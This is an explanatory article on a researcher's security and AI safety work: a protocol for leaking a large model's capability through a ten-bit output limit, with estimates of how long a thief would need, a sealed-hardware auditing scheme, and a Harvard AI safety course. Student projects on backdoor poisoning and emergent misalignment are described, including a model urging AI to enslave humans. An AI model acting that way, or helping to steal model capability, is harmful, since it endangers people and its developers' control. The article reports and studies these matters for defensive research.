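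Haiku doesn't have to send its questions to Opus, because an identical copy of Haiku on the server can generate them from the same prompt. If rounding differences caused the two copies to produce different questions, the copy outside could send its questions to the server, since the limit applies only to outgoing data. Either way, ten bits leave the server. A typical Opus answer to one of the competition problems is 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits, so the compression ratio is about 0.0006.

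### How much do the ten answers add?

According to the paper's summary, ten questions recover 23% to 72% of the "capability gap" between Haiku and Opus on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The team calculated these figures by taking the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved, and counting how many Haiku got right after the protocol. The figures are therefore not shares of the difference between the two models' scores, and they leave out problems that Haiku had already solved but might now get wrong. In a separate check, such losses roughly matched Haiku's ordinary inconsistency from one attempt to the next. That inconsistency also inflates the recovery rate, because a model that failed a problem once will sometimes solve it on a second try without help.

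To find out how much of the improvement came from Opus, the team ran the same protocol with Haiku answering its own questions. They also ran it with Opus both asking and answering.

| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
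| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| MBPP (Python programming) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

The 72% at the top of the range comes from 12 problems, and Haiku recovered 67% of them without Opus. Across all 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 19% by answering its own questions and 21% with answers from Opus. So the ten bits from Opus account for roughly 11 more problems, and most of the benefit comes from making Haiku check its work. Rinberg and colleagues accept this for the easier benchmarks but argue that Opus's knowledge matters more on the harder ones. In the table, Opus's answers add only about 1.5 percentage points on MBPP and Humanity's Last Exam, and they lower the score on AIME. The gains on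 MBPP and Humanity's Last Exam are clear only when Opus also asks the questions. The team uses that version to simulate a better questioner, since Opus's questions would also count toward the limit and would take far more than ten bits.

The team also gave Opus the correct solution as a reference while it answered, which no real service could do. This may have made little difference here, since Opus had already solved these problems once. On problems that Opus cannot solve, its answers could mislead Haiku. The paper reports recovery over a wider set that includes such problems, but that result is hard to interpret because the paper classes 18.9% of the AIME problems as ones that all three Claude models failed, although Opus's own failure rate was only 5.6%.

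The transcripts show that in 31% of the successful cases, Opus answered yes to every question and Haiku changed its answer anyway. In another 37%, most answers were yes but one or two exposed a misunderstanding, such as a misreading of "10 times more than". When the protocol failed, Haiku had often checked every step of a solution that was wrong from the start. On programming tasks, it asked about style when the bug was elsewhere. Asking 100 questions instead of ten helped little, so the weakness seems to be in the questions themselves. The format also cannot supply some facts. For example, a model that cannot calculate the square root of 17 will struggle to get its decimals from yes/no answers.

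Rinberg writes that the protocol "is not ready to be put into production", because it works on only some responses. He estimates that if it worked on all of them, copying the model in his example would take 250 days. He suggests falling back on ordinary arithmetic coding whenever the large model detects that the small one has failed, but most of the compressed data would then come from the fallback. If the protocol handled half the traffic and the rest were compressed at a ratio of 0.1, the average would be about 0.05 and the thief would need about 20 days. Rewriting already does better than that on similar text, so for now, as Rinberg argues, reliable twofold gains are worth more than occasional hundredfold ones.

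### An auditor in a sealed machine

In 2026 Rinberg also applied the idea of strictly limiting what leaves a machine to cases where one party wants to check something in another's private data. A customer may want proof that an AI company scans her chats only for dangerous requests, or an outside auditor may want to know whether the company trains on personal data. Cryptographers have worked on such problems since 1982, when Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. Their methods can be very slow and require a formally defined question. "Is this conversation about work?" has no formal definition, but a language model can usually answer it. Ilia Shumailov, one of Rinberg's co-authors on the noise paper, and colleagues had already argued that a capable model could replace a trusted third party.

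Rinberg's version, Auditor-in-a-Box, runs an open model inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that hides its data from the machine's operator and can prove which code it runs. When a program loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it and signs the result. Anyone can compare this with the fingerprint of the published code to check whether the code was changed. Outsiders can then verify how a company handles data instead of relying on its promise.

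The hardware will run a bad program as faithfully as a good one, so the two parties first have to agree on a plan. The plan lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. Each step is either a piece of code or a prompt for a named open model, and both parties sign the whole. Rinberg's worked example involves a user and an AI company that may ask one thing about her chats, namely what share of them concern work and what share are personal:

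1. The user uploads her conversations and the company submits its question, both in encrypted form.
2. The model checks that the question is one the plan allows.
3. It labels each conversation as work or personal.
4. Code adds up the labels and applies a privacy filter, which blocks personal details, raw text and groups smaller than three.
5. The totals leave the machine, and nothing else does.

Suppose she uploads 40 conversations and the model labels 28 of them as work. The company learns only the 70% to 30% split, not what she wrote. If it had asked about her political views, the question would have failed at the second step. But the filter is weaker than differential privacy, in which Rinberg trained. If the company ran the plan on 40 conversations and again after she added one more, the change in the totals would reveal the new conversation's label. Adding noise to the totals would prevent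 this.

### Appeals and two proposed uses

The model will sometimes flag something innocent, so Rinberg proposes an appeals process, which assumes that if a flag is wrong, some context must exist that shows it. The flagged party has a set time to produce that context. They can correct a detail in the data, such as a misspelling, and rerun the check, or propose a second question, for instance to show that what looked like a public figure's name is the name of an internal product. The machine evaluates both kinds of appeal under prompts that the two parties have signed. A public log records every appeal, so if someone keeps altering the data until it passes, the log shows the earlier rejections.

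Rinberg thinks this can settle "basically any dispute", which would let auditors make the model more sensitive and accept more false alarms. The claim seems too strong, because the context that would clear a company may exist only in an employee's memory or in records that the plan excludes. Appeals also don't catch violations the model misses, since the party that benefits from a missed violation has no reason to report it.

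The first of his two proposed uses is for customers who insist that an AI company delete their conversations at once. The company can then check only one request at a time, and may miss a series of requests that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Under his scheme, the company would keep the conversations encrypted, and only the sealed machine would hold the key. The company could search them later, but only with the kinds of question the customer had agreed to. Rinberg acknowledges that this is no longer zero retention, because the records exist and a security failure could expose them.

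The second use is repeated auditing by outsiders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already placed a tester inside Anthropic. Rinberg imagines such a visitor working out which questions matter, for example whether the company trains on its model's written reasoning, and leaving behind an automated check that reports a single bit each week. The check alone could not rule out the same practice on another system. It would also depend on the company supplying complete and honest data, which the hardware cannot verify. The auditor would have to return regularly to confirm that the check was still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions.

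### What stands between the prototype and real use

Rinberg and his collaborators released working code and a public demonstration that runs on real secure hardware. He acknowledges that anyone can sign in to the demonstration as either party and see both sides' data, that a restart may erase the plans, and that ordinary users would find the interface difficult. No opponent with a real interest in breaking the system has tried.

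A finished product would still have other limits. Researchers have found ways to extract data from trusted execution environments, so the scheme is only as secure as the current hardware. This matters more for two rival states, which would not trust a commercial cloud provider, than for two acquaintances, who might. Even a highly capable model may lack the background to answer a question about a company's internal systems. It may also be open to prompt injection, in which text in the data misleads it about its task. A plan that releases only one bit limits how much such a failure could leak, but that bit could still be wrong.

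*Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier project by a different group, ran AI safety benchmarks inside trusted execution environments on Amazon's cloud. The results were as expected, but the runs cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processing on a CPU and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs large models. Such a cost would be far easier to bear for a weekly one-bit check than for continuous monitoring of every customer's conversations.

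## Teaching Harvard's AI safety course with Boaz Barak

In autumn 2025, as his first security papers appeared, Rinberg was head teaching assistant for CS 2881R, Harvard's first course on AI safety. Boaz Barak taught it while working part-time as a Catalyst Professor at Harvard and on the alignment team at OpenAI, as he explains in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025). The course website, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), also lists Natalie Abreu, Sunny Qin and Hanlin Zhang as teaching fellows. The course is the earliest documented link between Rinberg and Barak, who was his co-adviser by February 2026.

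### How the course worked

In July 2025, Barak announced in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* that he would cap enrollment because computing resources were limited and he wanted to keep discussion workable. Applicants had to submit "homework zero" about two weeks later. According to Rinberg's *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, 274 people filled in the interest form and about 70 took the course, roughly half of them experienced undergraduates. The staff selected students based on their homework, interest and background.

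For homework zero, applicants replicated emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in early 2025, after training a model to write insecure code without warning the user. On unrelated subjects, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. Applicants followed a later version by Edward Turner and colleagues, who produced the effect in much smaller open models that a student could afford to train. The course refunded up to $40 of each applicant's computing costs.

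The class met for nearly three hours every Thursday. Students read papers beforehand and commented on them in Perusall, an online reading tool. In most weeks a group of about four also presented a small experiment. For the session on how developers train language models, the website listed a proposed experiment to find the best persona for a prompt. Students would begin prompts with "You are" and one of 10,000 well-known names, then use reinforcement learning to favour the names that raised the model's benchmark scores. Barak had feared that the groups would have too little time to achieve anything, but by late September he was pleased with the results. He also valued the failures, which researchers rarely hear about.

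For the midterm, groups replicated one of five suggested papers and added a small extension, such as a different model, dataset or prompt. The final project was a paper of five to ten pages and a poster. Students could either extend a replication or attempt open-ended research. The staff gave more weight to purpose, evaluations and the review of earlier work when judging open-ended projects. Every group wrote a one-page proposal and had to meet a teaching assistant. Most met with Rinberg, who calls himself the most "AI safety pilled" of the staff, and he limited each meeting to 30 minutes.

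Rinberg counts about 23 final projects, of which Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) presents 19. One group fine-tuned 175 Llama models to measure how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The backdoor worked half the time when poisoned examples made up about 3.6% of the training data. Two groups worked on a problem that interested Rinberg, how to identify a model from its answers alone. One of them picked the right model from seven candidates 89% of the time.

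### A worked example: detecting an injected concept

Ely Hahami, Lavik Jain and Ishaan Sinha chose a recent result from Anthropic. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had inserted concepts into the internal activity of Claude models and found that the models could detect and name them in about 20% of trials. Lindsey was one of the guests at the course's session on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), the three students repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

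1. They ran the model on text about a concept, such as satellites, and recorded the activity in one of its layers as a list of numbers.
2. They subtracted the average activity for unrelated words. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a vector v that represents the concept.
3. While the model was answering a question, they added α·v to the activity in that layer. The number α sets the strength of the injection.
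4. They told the model that a researcher might have injected a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

Another language model graded the answers. To succeed, Llama had to answer coherently, report an injection and name the right concept. The students tried many combinations of layer, strength and type of vector, and then changed the question to see whether Llama could still detect and name the injected concept.

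| Task | Random guessing | Best setting | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the concept and name it | 0% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Decide whether a given concept was injected | 50% | 60.0% | 19.6% |
| Pick the concept from two options | 50% | 55.6% | 24.2% |
| Pick the concept from ten options | 10% | 18.2% | 2.3% |
| Classify the strength into four levels | 25% | 70.0% | 18.3% |

The overall rates can fall below chance because incoherent answers count as failures. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the ability is fragile, since the model did little better than chance when it only had to choose from a list. When they injected two concepts at once, the model never identified both. They warn against relying on models' reports about themselves as a safety measure.

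The match with Anthropic's 20% comes from the best of many settings, which weakens it as evidence. There also seem to have been few trials, since 2 out of 11 and 5 out of 9 would give the reported 18.2% and 55.6%.

The students' most surprising finding was that the model could judge an injection's strength with up to 70% accuracy. But that score comes from a setting where the strength was fixed at 9, so the right answer was always "moderate". A model that tended to say "moderate" regardless of the injection would score well there. A better test would vary the strength at each layer and check whether the model's answers change accordingly.

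### Rinberg's case for replication

Rinberg thinks academics should do more work of this kind. He writes that many AI safety papers have the flavour of "we tried a thing and it worked". He considers such papers valuable, but wants academics to find out when the results stop holding and how specific the claims are.

Replication also helps with grading. Rinberg wants tasks that are hard to do and easy to check, and a grader can quickly compare a student's main result with the published one. The required extension makes students do more than run an AI coding tool on existing code, though he expects that better tools may eventually make this too easy as well. The extension is also harder to grade than the replication. In the Llama project, anyone can compare the 20% with Anthropic's figure, but a grader has to work out how the students measured the 70% to see the problem with it.

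He wants more universities to offer such a course and wrote his retrospective partly as a guide for them. In the comments, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) invited faculty and graduate students to apply for funding and said the funder might help with administrative costs. Barak offered about $50 per group for computing on the midterm and $500 for each final project, and most students used much less.

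Staff time may be harder to find. Rinberg says that he spent a lot of time on the course and that it needed staff willing to do the same, although later versions could reuse its structure. He doubts that it would have gone as well with undergraduates, because the instructions were often loose and the staff relied on students who wanted to learn. But he believes a similar course could work without Barak's contacts and with less famous speakers. The Harvard course can't confirm that, because its guest lectures were among the things students praised most.

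In future years, Rinberg would share the grading rubrics early and start the final projects before November, since the November start left students only about a month. He would also enforce the reading a little more. The weekly experiments took a lot of work for no credit, so he would give the groups doing them clearer guidance and either extra credit or exemption from the midterm. He would write another long list of project ideas, even though only about five projects came from the first one.

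### What students thought

Harvard's evaluation report (2025) includes responses from 44 of the course's 65 students. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department, and 23 of them gave it the top mark. Of the 32 who answered a question about their future studies or job, 18 said the course had affected their plans "quite a bit" or "very much so".

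Feedback on students' work scored lower, at 3.59 against a departmental average of 3.68. One student wanted the teaching fellows to be more present, "except Roy – he did a great job". Another wrote that a single hardworking fellow had devised the assignments. If so, the course depended heavily on one person and would be harder for another university to copy.

Rinberg also sent out his own form, which 21 of 69 students answered. He had ChatGPT summarize the responses and edited the summary very little. It is close to Harvard's report, but some students probably answered both surveys, so it adds only limited support for the report's findings.

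Many complaints in both surveys were about organization. Students wanted earlier notice of projects and grading, and disliked having to follow the course across Slack, Perusall, Google Forms and a separate website. Several asked for more technical depth, through problem sets or more technical lectures. One who had enjoyed homework zero was surprised that the class was mostly reading. Barak had worried in September that students would learn less if the lectures became too philosophical. But he also described the course as a "tasting menu" of subjects, and was not sure he wanted to change that.

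The harshest critic in Harvard's report wrote that the course took the industry's safety research "as gospel". This student wanted more time to question guest speakers and thought putting almost every session on YouTube discouraged controversy. Similar wording appears in several parts of the report, so one person may have written all of it. But Rinberg's summary of his own form also mentions a "reasonably strong desire" for more critical discussion, including of the guests' work. In Harvard's survey, 27 of 29 students said they were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics, which suggests lack of time was a bigger obstacle than fear of speaking up.

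### The course and OpenAI

The lack of challenge to industry speakers was more sensitive because Barak worked at OpenAI. The course website disclosed a potential conflict of interest and invited students to raise any concerns with him, the other staff or the engineering school. It also said he would consider it a great success if graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

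In September, Barak wrote that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI. Aaron Scher commented that this surprised him because he had heard of many AI safety programmes that attracted speakers from across the field, and he suggested cold emails. Barak replied with a list of seven confirmed guests from other organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR. He said he had a better idea of who would suit the course at OpenAI than elsewhere, and that he wanted each lecture to build on earlier ones instead of repeating a guest's standard talk.

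The website lists ten guest lecturers, four of them from OpenAI. The others include Keri Warr, Rinberg's co-author on the security papers, who took part in a session that covered protecting model weights. The only guest listed for the sessions on content policy and economic impact is from OpenAI.

The subject came up again in the comments on Rinberg's retrospective, where one commenter welcomed the course but objected to OpenAI's stated aim of developing AI capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The commenter considered this at least as dangerous as creating mirror-life bacteria, organisms made of mirror-image molecules that natural defences might not stop, and feared that courses like this one dismiss such dangers and focus on short-term harms that could embarrass AI companies.

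A second commenter did not think closeness to OpenAI was a problem in itself, as long as the instructor made clear that many reasonable people consider the companies' conduct highly irresponsible. The commenter "somewhat" trusted that the course had handled this reasonably, but worried more that people with stronger concerns about AI safety rarely get to teach such courses because of who ends up in academic computer science.

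The course covered recursive self-improvement in a session on 9 October. In *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025), Joshua Qin describes the central question as when AI that helps develop AI would turn gradual progress into self-sustaining acceleration. The reading list included forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" and a case against one. So if the first commenter meant that the course ignored the subject, the commenter was wrong. But the commenter's main point was that companies should perhaps not attempt recursive self-improvement, and the readings deal mainly with how fast it could proceed.

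Barak taught the course again in autumn 2026. According to his blog, it kept the Thursday sessions, guest speakers, lecture recordings and student notes, and at least one lecture still had an experiment. Recursive self-improvement moved up to the fourth lecture, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones spoke on the economics of AI, a topic for which the 2025 website had listed OpenAI's chief economist. These choices partly address the complaint about speakers. The blog's list of lectures includes the speakers and student note-takers but not the teaching staff, so it is unclear whether Rinberg returned. It is also unclear from the list whether students got their projects and rubrics earlier.
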